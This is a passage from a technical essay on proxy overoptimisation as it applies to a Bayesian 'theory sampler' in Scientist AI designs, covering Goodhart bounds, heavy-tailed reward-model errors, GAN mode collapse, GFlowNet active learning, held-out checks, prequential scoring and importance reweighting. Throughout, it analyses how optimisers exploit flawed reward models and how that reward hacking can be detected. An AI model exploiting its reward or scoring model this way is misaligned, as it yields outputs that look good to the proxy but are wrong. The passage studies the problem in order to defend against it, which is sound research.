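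Marklund and colleagues' positive result, which they call Goldilocks' Law, holds for the same KL-penalised objective as in RLHF. Under a mild condition, for any limit on the proxy's information, however low, optimising some proxy at some strength gives a better policy than the best one chosen without information about the reward. The negative result depends heavily on the independence assumption, but real outcomes resemble one another and a learned reward generalises between them. They extend the bound to rewards that are constant within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement stays very large because whole groups can also be hard to reach.

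### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues prove their heavy-tail theorem by constructing a policy that gives a small probability $c/t$ to responses with rewards above a threshold $t$ and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This adds at least about $c$ to the average reward. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model is approximately $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{1}{F(t)}$, where $F(t)$ is the probability that the starting model produces a response with reward above $t$. If $F$ falls more slowly than any exponential, $\ln(1/F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

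Suppose the reward exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$. A policy that gives 1% probability to rewards above 1,000 raises the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the threshold to a million and lowering the probability to one in 100,000 gives the same gain with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead exceeds $x$ with probability $e^{-x}$, each of these policies gains about 10 with a KL divergence of almost 10 nats, so the KL penalty limits the gain.

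In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) reach a similar conclusion about selection without a KL penalty. They add an independent error to a true goal and study how well the measured total correlates with the goal among the highest-scoring options. As selection gets harder, the correlation falls to zero very slowly if the errors are Gaussian. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, it turns negative, so selecting harder does harm. For thick tails, their rule of thumb is that a measure whose overall correlation with the goal is 0.99 shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14%.

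To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the rewards that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The scores of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did those of the 7-billion-parameter Starling model on text from a chatbot. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. A policy that used the best one 1% of the time would have gained 0.03 in reward at a divergence of 13 nats, so the search found nothing a policy could exploit at low divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

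Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also note, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar prompts. They studied heavy tails in two other settings. In the first, they created the tails artificially, mainly by raising a proxy's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. In the second, they used adversarial tokens to exploit a reward model's own weaknesses, which produced heavy-tailed rewards. With the artificial scores, training under a KL penalty became unstable, and higher proxy scores no longer reliably meant higher gold scores. In both settings, proxy and gold scores agreed better under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily than KL does. Under the Rényi penalty, the optimal weights grow as a power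 of the score instead of exponentially, so a theory sampler that used it would no longer sample the posterior, even with exact scores.

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true utility shouldn't make the gold score fall, as it did in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and his co-authors think the errors in those experiments depended on utility. In their example, utility is a standard Gaussian variable, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of utility. Yet a very high sum of utility and error is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large utility, so hard selection picks options whose utility is at most 1. They also leave open the possibility that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

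### From responses to theories

Chatbot developers can stop optimising near the peak of the gold curve, but in a theory sampler the data determine how far the posterior lies from the prior. If the data single out one theory with a 100-bit description, the posterior is about 69 nats from the prior. Best-of-n sampling would need more than $10^{30}$ draws to move that far. Gao and colleagues stopped at 10 nats, and Aouad and colleagues at 8. Divergences aren't strictly comparable between methods, but the fitted curves were never tested anywhere near 69 nats.

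A small example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the strength matters. A model can produce three outputs with starting probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward ranks the two common outputs correctly, but a maximiser picks the rare third one, which is the worst. Now treat the outputs as three theories and the rewards as estimated log-likelihoods per observation, up to a common constant. A perfect sampler then behaves as follows:

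| Observations | Probability of the best theory | Probability of the worst theory | Average quality | Divergence from the prior (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.2 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.40 | 3.9 |

This is the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured, with the number of observations in place of the training step. A chatbot developer who saw this curve would stop at 30. A theory sampler that stopped there would ignore most of the evidence or give it less weight, which is a form of the tempering discussed under regularisation. A strictly Bayesian sampler therefore cannot directly use the advice to match the divergence budget to the training data, but the advice does suggest that a dataset can be too large for the estimator that scores it.

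The per-observation sum also limits what we can learn from the tail measurements. A reward model scores a response only once, and it has no counterpart to the errors a likelihood estimator makes when it blurs a false theory's predictions. If a theory gives an observation that really occurred a probability of $e^{-20}$ and the network gives it 10%, that single observation overrates the theory by almost 18 nats. Light tails on ordinary chatbot text are no evidence about such cases. Researchers would have to measure the errors in false theories' scores directly.

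Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiments is that a gold model replaced human judgement, which removed the gap between the labels and what people really want. A theory sampler has no such gap, because the theory and the data determine the likelihood even when computing it is impractical. Gao and colleagues' synthetic design is therefore a closer model of a theory sampler than of real RLHF. However, their gold and proxy models share an architecture, and they warn that reward models may be substantially correlated. A network's errors relative to an exact likelihood calculation could be larger than the proxy's errors relative to the gold model.

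Because its target is definite, a likelihood estimator also errs for a different reason than a reward model does. A reward model errs largely because a limited set of comparisons contains too little information about people's preferences, and the bounds with $\ln M$ and $p_{\text{att}}$ both count information. A likelihood estimator is given the theory and the data and lacks only computation, so neither bound applies to it unless it has to learn every theory's score separately. In that case, training data that covered $2M$ theories would support a divergence of at most about $\ln(2M)$, and picking out a theory with a 100-bit description would take about $6 \times 10^{29}$ comparisons. A useful estimator has to estimate the scores of theories outside its training data, and reward-model experiments don't measure how well a network can do that.

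The limit $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ does carry over, because its proof doesn't depend on where the score comes from. If true log-likelihoods are Gaussian across the prior with standard deviation $\tau$, a perfect sampler with exact scores moves $\tau^2/2$ nats from the prior and gains $\tau^2$ nats, the maximum for that divergence. Independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ raise the divergence to $(\tau^2 + \sigma^2)/2$ without adding to the true gain. Errors account for $\sigma^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$ of the movement, and the remaining share, $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, is the fraction that Gao and colleagues derived for independent noise. As in their experiments, errors that depend on the theory would cause the more serious losses.

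Developers can also rescore theories more accurately by using more computation, which isn't possible in RLHF, where the gold score is a person's considered judgement. A longer calculation can bring the estimate as close to the true likelihood as the available computation allows, and for small theories it can be exact. Researchers could therefore repeat the experiment of Gao and colleagues with theories in place of responses. They would train estimators of several sizes on theories small enough to score exactly, train a sampler against each estimator, and plot the average exact score of the sampled theories as the dataset grows. If the exact score fell while the estimated one rose, they would have found overoptimisation, and the point where it began would show how much data an estimator of that size can support.

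## GANs and active learning: retraining the estimator on what the sampler proposes

The reward models in those experiments stayed fixed while a policy optimised against them. Developers could instead retrain the estimator during sampling, using the sampler's proposals as new training examples. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and others introduced in 2014, are the best-studied example of two networks trained against each other in this way.

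A GAN's generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, such as images. Its discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and estimates the probability that it came from the real data rather than from the generator. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, write the objective as

$$f(G, D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\ln D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\ln(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

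Training adjusts $D$ to raise $f$ and $G$ to lower it.

### How a generator exploits a discriminator

Suppose a sample $x$ has probability $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ in the real data and $p_G(x)$ in the generator's output. Its contribution to $f$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x) \ln D(x) + p_G(x) \ln(1 - D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_G(x)}$$

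The log-odds of the optimal discriminator $D^*(x)$ equal $\ln p_{\text{data}}(x) - \ln p_G(x)$. A discriminator therefore estimates a difference of log-probabilities, much as the classifier in neural ratio estimation does, and we can measure a real discriminator's score errors in nats.

For a fixed discriminator $D$, the best generator always outputs the single $x$ with the highest $D(x)$. That may be an odd image that $D$ scores too highly because nothing like it occurred in training. The objective doesn't reward variety, so the generator maximises $D(x)$, whereas a theory sampler spreads its draws in proportion to the scores. Metz et al. describe every ordinary generator update as a partial collapse toward one point.

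This can make training cycle. Suppose half the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces only cats. The optimal discriminator gives cats $0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3$ and dogs 1, so the generator switches to dogs. The discriminator then gives dogs 1/3 and cats 1, so the generator switches back. If the generator had switched only half its output to dogs, the discriminator would have given both animals 1/2 and training would have settled. Metz and colleagues compare this behaviour to rock-paper-scissors, where alternating gradient steps of a fixed size don't converge.

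Mode collapse occurs when a generator covers only a few of the data's modes (separate regions of high probability). Metz et al. tested an ordinary GAN on data that formed eight clusters arranged in a ring. The GAN rotated from one cluster to another and never gave more than one of them significant probability at a time.

Unrolling, a remedy for mode collapse, simulates $K$ further discriminator updates before each generator update and backpropagates through them. The generator's loss then accounts for how far the discriminator's score would fall if the generator put all its samples near one point. With ten simulated updates, the generator quickly spread over all eight clusters in the data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that fully training the discriminator takes tens of thousands of steps, yet simulating ten or fewer noticeably reduces mode collapse.

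A larger test used images of three handwritten digits, which have 1,000 possible combinations. The table shows how many combinations the generator produced and the KL divergence from its distribution over combinations to the data's.

| Simulated updates | Modes, discriminator ¼ of generator's size | KL | Modes, discriminator ½ of generator's size | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 5.99 | 628 | 2.58 |
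| 1 | 65 | 5.91 | 524 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 236 | 4.67 | 732 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 327 | 4.66 | 817 | 1.43 |

The number of modes overstates how good the results were. A generator that spread its output evenly over $k$ of the 1000 combinations would have a divergence of about $\ln(1000/k)$ nats. Output with a divergence of 5.99 is therefore as concentrated as an even spread over two or three combinations, and 4.66 corresponds to about ten. Doubling the size of the discriminator helped more than ten simulated updates did, though the results varied widely between runs.

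Later work found that mode collapse depends heavily on the setup. *AdaGAN* (2017) reports that simple GANs could generate all 1,000 combinations, so it did not reproduce the missing modes. *PacGAN* (2017) lets the discriminator judge several samples at once, which exposes a lack of variety. Its generator covered all 1,000 modes in every trial, while it lists the unrolled GAN at only 48.7 in the same comparison. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025), a modernised GAN covered all 1,000 with a divergence of 0.029, while an older architecture, DCGAN, covered 99 with a divergence of 3.40. Two networks that train against each other can thus reach nearly the right distribution, but they can fail badly with the wrong sizes or settings.

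### Why a likelihood estimator differs from a discriminator

Real images keep correcting a GAN's discriminator. If it scores dogs too low, the next batch of real images contains dogs, and training on them raises the score. Correcting a likelihood estimator the same way would require theories drawn from the true posterior, which nobody has, so someone has to calculate the correct score of a theory instead.

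In a GAN, the optimal discriminator's output depends on $p_G$, so it changes whenever the generator does, and it would be 1/2 for every sample if the generator ever matched the data. A theory's likelihood depends only on the theory and the data, so its exact score stays correct once developers have calculated it. They can therefore keep every exact score (a label, in the usual machine-learning sense) and train the estimator on all of them in every later round. The cycle between cats and dogs can't occur when the estimator is trained on the correct scores of both.

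If the set of theories is finite and the estimator fits its labels exactly, this process has to end, because in each round either the sampled theories already have the right scores or the new labels correct at least one error. But the sampler seldom draws theories that the estimator underrates, so their scores may stay wrong. The process could end with every sampled theory scored correctly and the best theory never sampled.

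### What the labels cost

An exact label requires summing over every setting of a theory's unstated variables. With 50 yes-or-no variables, the sum takes 13 days on a computer that adds a billion terms per second, and with 60 it takes 36 years. Long sampling runs take less time but only approximate the label. The sampler can draw another theory in a few passes through a network.

The number of labels needed matters as much as the effort each one takes. Suppose a million theories have the same true score, the estimator's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 5 nats, and labelling a theory corrects the estimate for that theory only. The largest error starts at about 24 nats. Labelling the 1,000 theories the estimator overrates most lowers it to 15, and labelling 100,000 lowers it to 6.4, which still multiplies a theory's weight by about 600. With $10^{12}$ theories, a million labels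 would lower the largest error only from 35 nats to 24.

Real estimators generalise, so one label can correct the scores of a whole family of theories that share a flaw. But retraining also changes the scores of unlabelled theories, and can raise some of them too far. The sampler generalises too, and learns to propose more theories with whatever feature the estimator overrates. Errors shrink only if labels remove them faster than retraining creates new ones and the sampler finds more. In experiments with learned scores, errors have shrunk in some cases and not in others.

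### Training the score and the sampler in turn

Zhang, Malkin and colleagues (2022), in *Generative Flow Networks for Discrete Probabilistic Modeling*, trained a GFlowNet together with its score. Their score is an energy function $\mathcal{E}(x)$, a network that assigns low values to likely objects, so that the probability of $x$ is proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$. The GFlowNet takes $e^{-\mathcal{E}(x)}$ as its reward and learns with the trajectory balance loss. Training then adjusts the parameters of the energy function in proportion to

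$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\nabla \mathcal{E}(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{sampler}}[\nabla \mathcal{E}(x)]$$

A step against this gradient lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of sampled ones. If a type of image makes up 1% of the data and 10% of the samples, its energy goes up and the sampler draws it less often. When the sampler matches the energy function perfectly, this update is an unbiased estimate of the maximum-likelihood gradient.

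Older methods draw the samples with a Markov chain, which may never reach some regions that the energy function overrates. The energy function then keeps spurious modes, regions of high probability that don't occur in the data. A sampler that readily finds overrated objects is useful here, because each one becomes a training example for the energy function. When Zhang and his co-authors train on a sampled object, they can also accept or reject it by a Metropolis–Hastings rule, which partly corrects for an imperfect sampler.

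One test used 2,000 samples from Ising models, which are grids of magnetic spins in which neighbours influence each other. On a 10-by-10 grid, the method had to estimate 4,950 possible interactions without knowing the shape of the grid. It was clearly more accurate than two Markov chain methods when interactions were weak, and about as accurate when they were strong. On three of four sets of black-and-white images, it gave held-out images a higher probability than the better Markov chain method did, and on the fourth it gave them a lower one.

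*GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) proposed training an energy function on both real data and the sampler's proposals, and compared this scheme to a GAN. Unlike a discriminator, the energy function has a fixed target, which is the log-probability of each object in the data, up to a constant. The scheme needs real objects, so it can correct scores for images but would need true theories to correct scores for theories.

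### Searching for sequences against a learned proxy

In drug and protein design there is no such supply either, but a laboratory or a simulator can score each candidate. Jain, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, repeat four steps:

1. Train a proxy network to predict the true score from all the candidates scored so far.
2. Train a GFlowNet with the proxy's output as its reward, plus a bonus for candidates about which the proxy is uncertain.
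3. Sample a batch of candidates from the GFlowNet.
4. Obtain the true scores of the batch from an "oracle", which stands in for the laboratory, and add them to the data.

The three tasks were to design peptides that kill microbes, short DNA sequences that bind to a human protein, and variants of a green fluorescent protein that glow brightly. The last two allowed only one round. The table shows the average true scores of the best candidates.

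| Task | Scored examples at the start | Rounds and batch size | GFlowNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antimicrobial peptides | 7,830 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| DNA binding | 32,898 | 1 of 128 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Fluorescent protein | 5,000 | 1 of 128 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

On the peptides, the GFlowNet's candidates were nearly twice as diverse as those of the method that narrowly beat it. The GFlowNet failed on the fluorescent protein. Jain and his co-authors explain that the data consisted of mutations of a single protein, and that a proxy trained on a biased part of such data can have spurious modes that the true score lacks. They corrected the result after publication, partly because it was sensitive to the proxy's starting conditions. Two methods that stay close to known sequences scored above 0.8 on the protein task, but one of them scored only 0.76 on the peptides, which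 Jain and colleagues attribute to its narrow search.

In *Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) compared the proxy's score with the true score for every eight-letter DNA sequence, which was possible because laboratory experiments have measured all 65,536 of them. They made the task harder by starting from only 1,024 low-scoring sequences, all similar to one another, and by setting every true score below 0.3 to zero. The proxy was accurate on its training sequences, but its correlation with the true score was lower for sequences less similar to them.

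The remedy restricts which sequences the GFlowNet trains on. It takes a high-scoring sequence that the oracle has already measured, masks each letter with probability $\delta$, and lets the GFlowNet fill in the gaps. $\delta$ was 0.5 for short sequences and 0.05 for proteins, so on average it changed at most about 12 of the fluorescent protein's 238 positions. The method lowered $\delta$ further when an ensemble of three proxies disagreed about the starting sequence.

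Over ten rounds of 128 candidates, this restricted search beat Jain's original method and the other methods on RNA, DNA and protein tasks. For the fluorescent protein and for a virus shell used in gene therapy, it found a sequence better than any in the starting data after one round, while most of the other methods never did. It also kept its lead when the proxy was trained on only the lowest-scoring parts of the data. Kim and colleagues say their method still has the basic drawbacks of active learning and needs more robust proxies and better estimates of the proxies' uncertainty.

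The oracle for the fluorescent protein results is itself a trained network, so the results show that a sampler can exploit the difference between two networks, but not how well either predicts a real protein's brightness.

Sequence design also requires less of the retraining loop than theory sampling would. A bad candidate wastes one experiment, and the final list contains only candidates with a true score. A theory sampler's answers depend on all the theories it draws, including those that nobody has labelled. Restricting its search to theories similar to the labelled ones would reduce exploitation, but the sampler would no longer draw from the posterior, and it could miss a true theory that resembles none of them.

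Developers can also label the theories that would improve the estimator most. *Why Pool When You Can Flow?* (2025) rewards a GFlowNet for proposing molecules that have standard drug-like properties and whose labels would help improve a classifier that predicts binding to a protein. Developers could train a second sampler in the same way to choose theories for labelling. It could reach underrated theories that the main sampler seldom draws.

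### The loop in the 2025 Scientist AI design

The Scientist AI proposal of 2025 also retrains its estimator on what the sampler produces. Its inference machine learns from the sampled theories' synthetic data as examples of how the world works, and then scores the next theories. The energy-based method instead uses its samples to lower the scores of whatever the sampler draws too often.

Bengio and Hu, in *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, argue that only computation limits the supply of such "fake examples", and propose training the two networks simultaneously. More synthetic data brings the inference machine closer to the world model but adds no information about whether the world model is right.

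Training on synthetic data from a theory should improve the inference machine's estimates for that theory, so the danger comes from theories that the sampler rarely draws. Suppose theory A is true, theory B is false, their priors are equal, and exact scores favour A by 10 nats. The inference machine scores B correctly, but its score for A is too low by $30/(1 + n/1000)$ nats after training on $n$ synthetic examples from A. Each round produces 10,000 examples, split between the two theories in proportion to how often the sampler draws them.

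If the sampler starts by drawing A half the time, A gets 5,000 examples and the inference machine's underrating of it falls to 5 nats. A then leads by 5 nats and its share rises to 99%. If the sampler starts by drawing A 1% of the time, A gets 100 examples and the underrating falls only to 27 nats. A then trails by 17 nats and its share drops to about 3 in 100 million, at which rate it would take more than 100,000 rounds to recover. The evidence is the same in both cases, and only the sampler's starting point differs. In the second case the training losses would still be low, because the sampler matches its scores and the inference machine predicts B's data well.

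Overrating a theory could also raise its score further. Suppose a theory attributes wet grass on rainless mornings to sprinkler timers but doesn't specify how often the timers run, so the inference machine has to estimate this from what it has learned. If the sampler overrates sprinkler theories, timers might run on 60% of the synthetic mornings, compared with 10% of real ones. After training on these mornings, the inference machine would give a wet, rainless morning a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.1, which adds 1.8 nats to the theory's score. The sampler would then draw the theory more often, making timers even more common in the synthetic data.

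Real observations can stop this, provided they include the cases where the theory fails. If the lawn is wet on 10 of 100 rainless mornings, the theory gains a total of 18 nats from those 10 and loses 73 from the other 90. If the dataset contains only the wet mornings, because people rarely write about dry lawns, the theory keeps its gain without the loss.

Data affect the sampler only through the inference machine's estimates, so even complete data can't correct errors in those estimates. Correcting them requires likelihoods calculated without the inference machine, both for some of the theories the sampler draws and for some competing theories it rarely or never draws. Held-out observations can provide a further check, even without retraining.

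Developers can also prevent the neglect itself. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest giving the Scientist AI access to all existing human theories and evaluating each one, so that it doesn't miss any of them. If developers also reserved a share of the synthetic data for these theories, the inference machine would keep training on them. In the example with A and B, reserving 5% of each round's examples for A lets A recover from a 1% start within four rounds. This works only if A is on the list of existing theories and more training reduces the error.

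The 2026 design replaces the synthetic data with a dataset of real examples, which connects the Predictor more directly to the world. But contested claims enter this dataset only as records of who said what, as LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* also explains. These records can correct the Predictor's errors about what people say, but they correct its errors about whether a claim is true only indirectly, through what the claim implies about other records.

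## Checking sampled theories with held-out data and independent evaluators

Retraining an estimator requires correct scores, and so does checking whether a trained sampler draws overrated theories. The easiest test is to hold back some observations, let the sampler choose theories without them, and measure how well the theories predict the held-back data. This exposes theories that overfit, but usually not theories that the estimator overrates, because the same estimator scores the held-back data and tends to repeat its error.

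### New data scored by the same network

Suppose a sampler proposes three theories to explain 100 dated mornings of wet or dry grass. The season theory predicts wet grass in winter and dry grass in summer, each with probability 0.8, and is right on 80 mornings. The list theory gives the observed result on each of the 100 dates a probability of 0.99, and gives wet and dry grass a probability of one half each on any other date. The garden-spirits theory gives every result a true probability of one half, but the network again treats it as if it predicted the seasonal pattern and scores it as highly as the season theory.

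Another 100 mornings then arrive, and the seasonal pattern again holds on 80 of them. The table gives log-likelihoods in nats.

| Theory | Old mornings, network's score | New mornings, network's score | New mornings, exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| List | −1 | −69 | −69 |
| Garden spirits | −50 | −50 | −69 |

If a badly chosen prior penalizes the list theory by only 20 extra bits, the list theory leads the season theory by 35 nats on the old mornings. It trails by 19 nats on the new ones, so held-out data reveal the problem. The network scores the garden-spirits theory as well on the new mornings as on the old ones. Testing on more mornings would not help, because the network overrates the theory by about 0.19 nats on each one, which adds up to 193 nats after 1,000 new mornings. Only the exact calculation shows that the theory predicts nothing.

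### Evaluators with different errors

Exact scores are the best independent evaluator when developers can compute them, because they measure the estimator's error directly. In the earlier example, the estimator overrated theory B by an average of 0.01 nats per observation. If that error varies between observations with a spread of 0.1 nats, exact scores for 400 observations would measure the average to within 0.005 nats, and 10,000 would measure it to within 0.001. But developers can compute exact scores only for small theories. A computer that adds a billion terms per second takes 18 minutes for a theory with 40 unstated yes-or-no variables, so 1,000 such theories would take 13 days. Developers could measure how the error grows from 10 to 40 variables, but they would have to extrapolate to larger theories.

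Simulation can check theories whose likelihoods take too long to calculate, because each run needs only one random setting of the theory's unstated variables, while calculating the likelihood means summing over every setting. Suppose 8,000 of 10,000 observed mornings were wet. Theory A gives wet grass a probability of 0.8 and theory B gives it 0.834, which reproduces the gap of 0.004 nats per observation between them. Simulating 10,000 mornings from B produces about 8,340 wet ones, give or take 37. The real count is nine standard deviations lower, which shows that B is wrong without calculating any likelihood.

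Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* points out that a failed check can mean either that the inference was inaccurate or that the simulator can't produce the observed data, and the check doesn't distinguish between them. Similarly, a theory sampler may fail the check because it chose an overrated theory or because its language can't express the true one. A theory can also pass and still be wrong, because the check covers only the statistics chosen for comparison. For example, if B were wrong only about how wet mornings cluster, the total count would not show it.

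A separately trained network helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the estimator's. Suppose both networks have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 5 nats, and the sampler has found a theory that the estimator overrates by 25 nats. If the errors are independent, the second network will score the theory about 25 nats lower, which is easy to notice. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the second network will overrate the theory by 22.5 nats on average, and the remaining 2.5-nat difference will be hard to tell from ordinary disagreement. Networks with the same architecture and training data may well have errors this correlated. In Bengio and colleagues' 2025 design, the inference machine learns from the world model's samples, and a second network trained the same way would also learn the sampler's mistakes.

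An experiment can sometimes test a theory's claim directly. If a theory says that a timer starts the sprinkler at five in the morning, someone can go outside at five and check. This test needs no score, but it works only for theories that state something observable, and each experiment takes time.

Developers have to keep whichever evaluator they choose out of the sampler's training. Once its scores become part of the reward, the sampler can shift toward theories that the evaluator scores too highly.

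### Scoring each observation before training on it

The limit on overrating requires an estimator that developers fixed before it had any contact with the data, so it fails once the network trains on them. Developers can restore it by arranging the observations $d_1, \dots, d_n$ in order and scoring each one with the network as it was before it trained on that observation:

$$\hat{P}(D \mid T) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \hat{P}_{i-1}(d_i \mid T, d_1, \dots, d_{i-1})$$

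$\hat{P}_{i-1}$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ observations. Its probabilities for $d_i$ sum to at most one, so summing the product of these probabilities over the possible values of $d_n$, then $d_{n-1}$ and so on back to $d_1$, also gives at most one. The whole procedure, including the training between observations, therefore acts as a single estimator fixed in advance. Statisticians call this procedure prequential scoring.

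A theory that names the book of 1,000 fair coin tosses can trigger the network's recall only if the network has already trained on those tosses. If the network scores the tosses in ten batches of 100 and trains on each batch only after scoring it, it has nothing to recall. No rule fixed before a fair toss can on average do better than assigning probability one half, so the score stays near −693 nats whether or not the theory names the book.

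A sampler usually proposes its theories after the network has trained on all the data. Developers can still score these theories on held-out data if they store a copy of the network from before it trained on each batch. The limit on overrating also holds for theories proposed later, because it covers the prior-weighted sum over all theories. However, the early copies were trained on little data and may fail to distinguish the theories that are hardest to compute.

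A version that uses less compute trains the network on the first half of the data, freezes it and scores only the second half. In the example with 10,000 observations, theory A's lead over theory B under exact scores would then be 27 nats instead of 47.

The 2025 Scientist AI design could leak data through the sampler. If the world model trains on all the observations and then produces synthetic data for the inference machine, the inference machine can learn about $d_i$ from that data without ever training on $d_i$. Each stored copy would therefore have to come from training both networks in full on earlier data only. For a pretrained language model, only observations made after its training text ends would be suitable. Even perfect sequential scoring would still give the garden spirits credit for the seasons, since a network can learn about seasons from earlier mornings.

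### Reweighting the sampled theories

If developers can calculate exact likelihoods for the theories that the sampler draws, they can correct its distribution without retraining anything. Each drawn theory gets the weight

$$w(T) = \frac{P(D \mid T)}{\hat{P}(D \mid T)} = e^{-\varepsilon(T)}$$

In the lawn example, 300 draws from the misled sampler contain about 200 sprinkler theories, 60 rain theories and 40 that combine both. Weighting the sprinkler theories by 1/10 and the others by 1 gives counts of 20, 60 and 40, which are in the correct proportions.

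These weights assume that the sampler matches its reward perfectly. For an imperfect GFlowNet, one can weight whole trajectories instead:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{P(T)\,P(D \mid T)\,\prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)}{\prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}$$

This also corrects the sampler's own errors, and the average of $w(\tau)$ over many draws estimates the exact denominator of Bayes' rule.

Reweighting wastes most of the draws when the weights are very unequal. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}} = (\sum_i w_i)^2 / \sum_i w_i^2$. It equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same and falls toward one when a single weight dominates. For the 300 lawn theories, it is 141, or 47%.

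For many comparable theories with Gaussian errors of spread $\sigma$, the errors of the sampled theories are Gaussian with mean $\sigma^2$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The average weight is then $e^{-\sigma^2/2}$ and the average squared weight is 1, so the usable fraction is

$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{(e^{-\sigma^2/2})^2}{1} = e^{-\sigma^2}$$

| Spread of errors σ (nats) | Usable fraction | Draws needed for 100 effective ones |
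|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 272 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 5,460 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,100 | 810,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 8.9 million | 890 million |

Each newly drawn theory needs its own exact likelihood. If computing one takes 13 days, as it does with 50 unstated variables, one effective draw at $\sigma = 3$ requires nearly 290 years of computing, though many computers can share the work.

Astronomers already use this method where they can calculate exact likelihoods. In *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, Dax, Green and colleagues (2022) trained a network to propose the masses, spins and positions of merging black holes from detector data. They weighted each proposal by its prior times its exact likelihood, divided by the network's probability of proposing it. Across 42 observed mergers, the median effective sample size was 10.9% of the number of proposals with one signal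 model and 4.4% with another. If the log weights were Gaussian, 10.9% would correspond to a standard deviation of about 1.5 nats.

For one event, the correction reduced the largest single-parameter discrepancy between the network's results and those of a standard method from 0.053 to 0.002 nats, about the level at which researchers treat two results as identical. *Simulation-based Inference for Gravitational Waves from Binary Neutron Stars* (2026) reports a harder case. On the simulated signal where the network did worst, only 0.2% of a million draws were usable, but reweighting reduced the error in the mass estimates from 0.355 to about 0.01 bits. The draws took 80 seconds and the reweighting about 12 hours of processor time.

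A low effective sample size is also a warning sign. In the study by Dax and colleagues, several events with a very low usable fraction of samples had glitches in the detector data, and one may have been a noise fluctuation. When they ran the method on data that contained a glitch but no signal, the usable fraction was about 0.001%.

### Theories the sampler never proposed

Reweighting can change the weight of a theory only if the sampler has drawn it, and the effective sample size can fail to reveal the error for the same reason. In the example with theories A and B, a perfect sampler that uses the faulty scores draws B almost every time. If every draw is B, each has the same weight, $e^{-100}$, so the effective sample size equals the number of draws and the usable fraction appears to be 100%, when it is actually about one in $10^{23}$.

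The size of the weights is a clue, since a weight of $e^{-100}$ means that the estimator overrates B by 100 nats. But if it overrated every theory by 100 nats, the weights would be just as small and the error would do no harm. To tell the two cases apart, developers need exact scores for some of B's rivals. Including the priors, the exact scores are −5,061 for B and −5,014 for A, so it would be enough for developers to include A in a list of theories that they always score exactly, whatever the sampler proposes.

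Dax and colleagues' method has some protection against missing regions of the posterior, because their network learned from simulated pairs of parameters and data. Its training loss becomes infinite if it gives zero probability to parameters that are possible under the true posterior. A GFlowNet lacks this protection because its loss applies only to the trajectories that training visits. Dax and colleagues also reweighted a different sampler's output for one event, and the two estimates of the total probability of the data agreed closely. They treat this as an indication rather than proof, because the test wasn't fully independent.

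Another precaution is to draw some samples from broader distributions than the learned posterior. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026) takes 60% of its proposals from the network's posterior, 30% from a widened version of it, and 10% uniformly from the prior's full range. This lowers the fraction of usable samples but covers regions where the network's posterior puts too little probability. A theory sampler could similarly take 10% of its draws from the prior over theories. Theory A, with a 20-bit description, would then appear about once in ten million draws instead of once in $10^{23}$. A theory with a 100-bit description would take about $10^{31}$ draws to appear, so this precaution only works for short theories.

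### Reusing the held-out data

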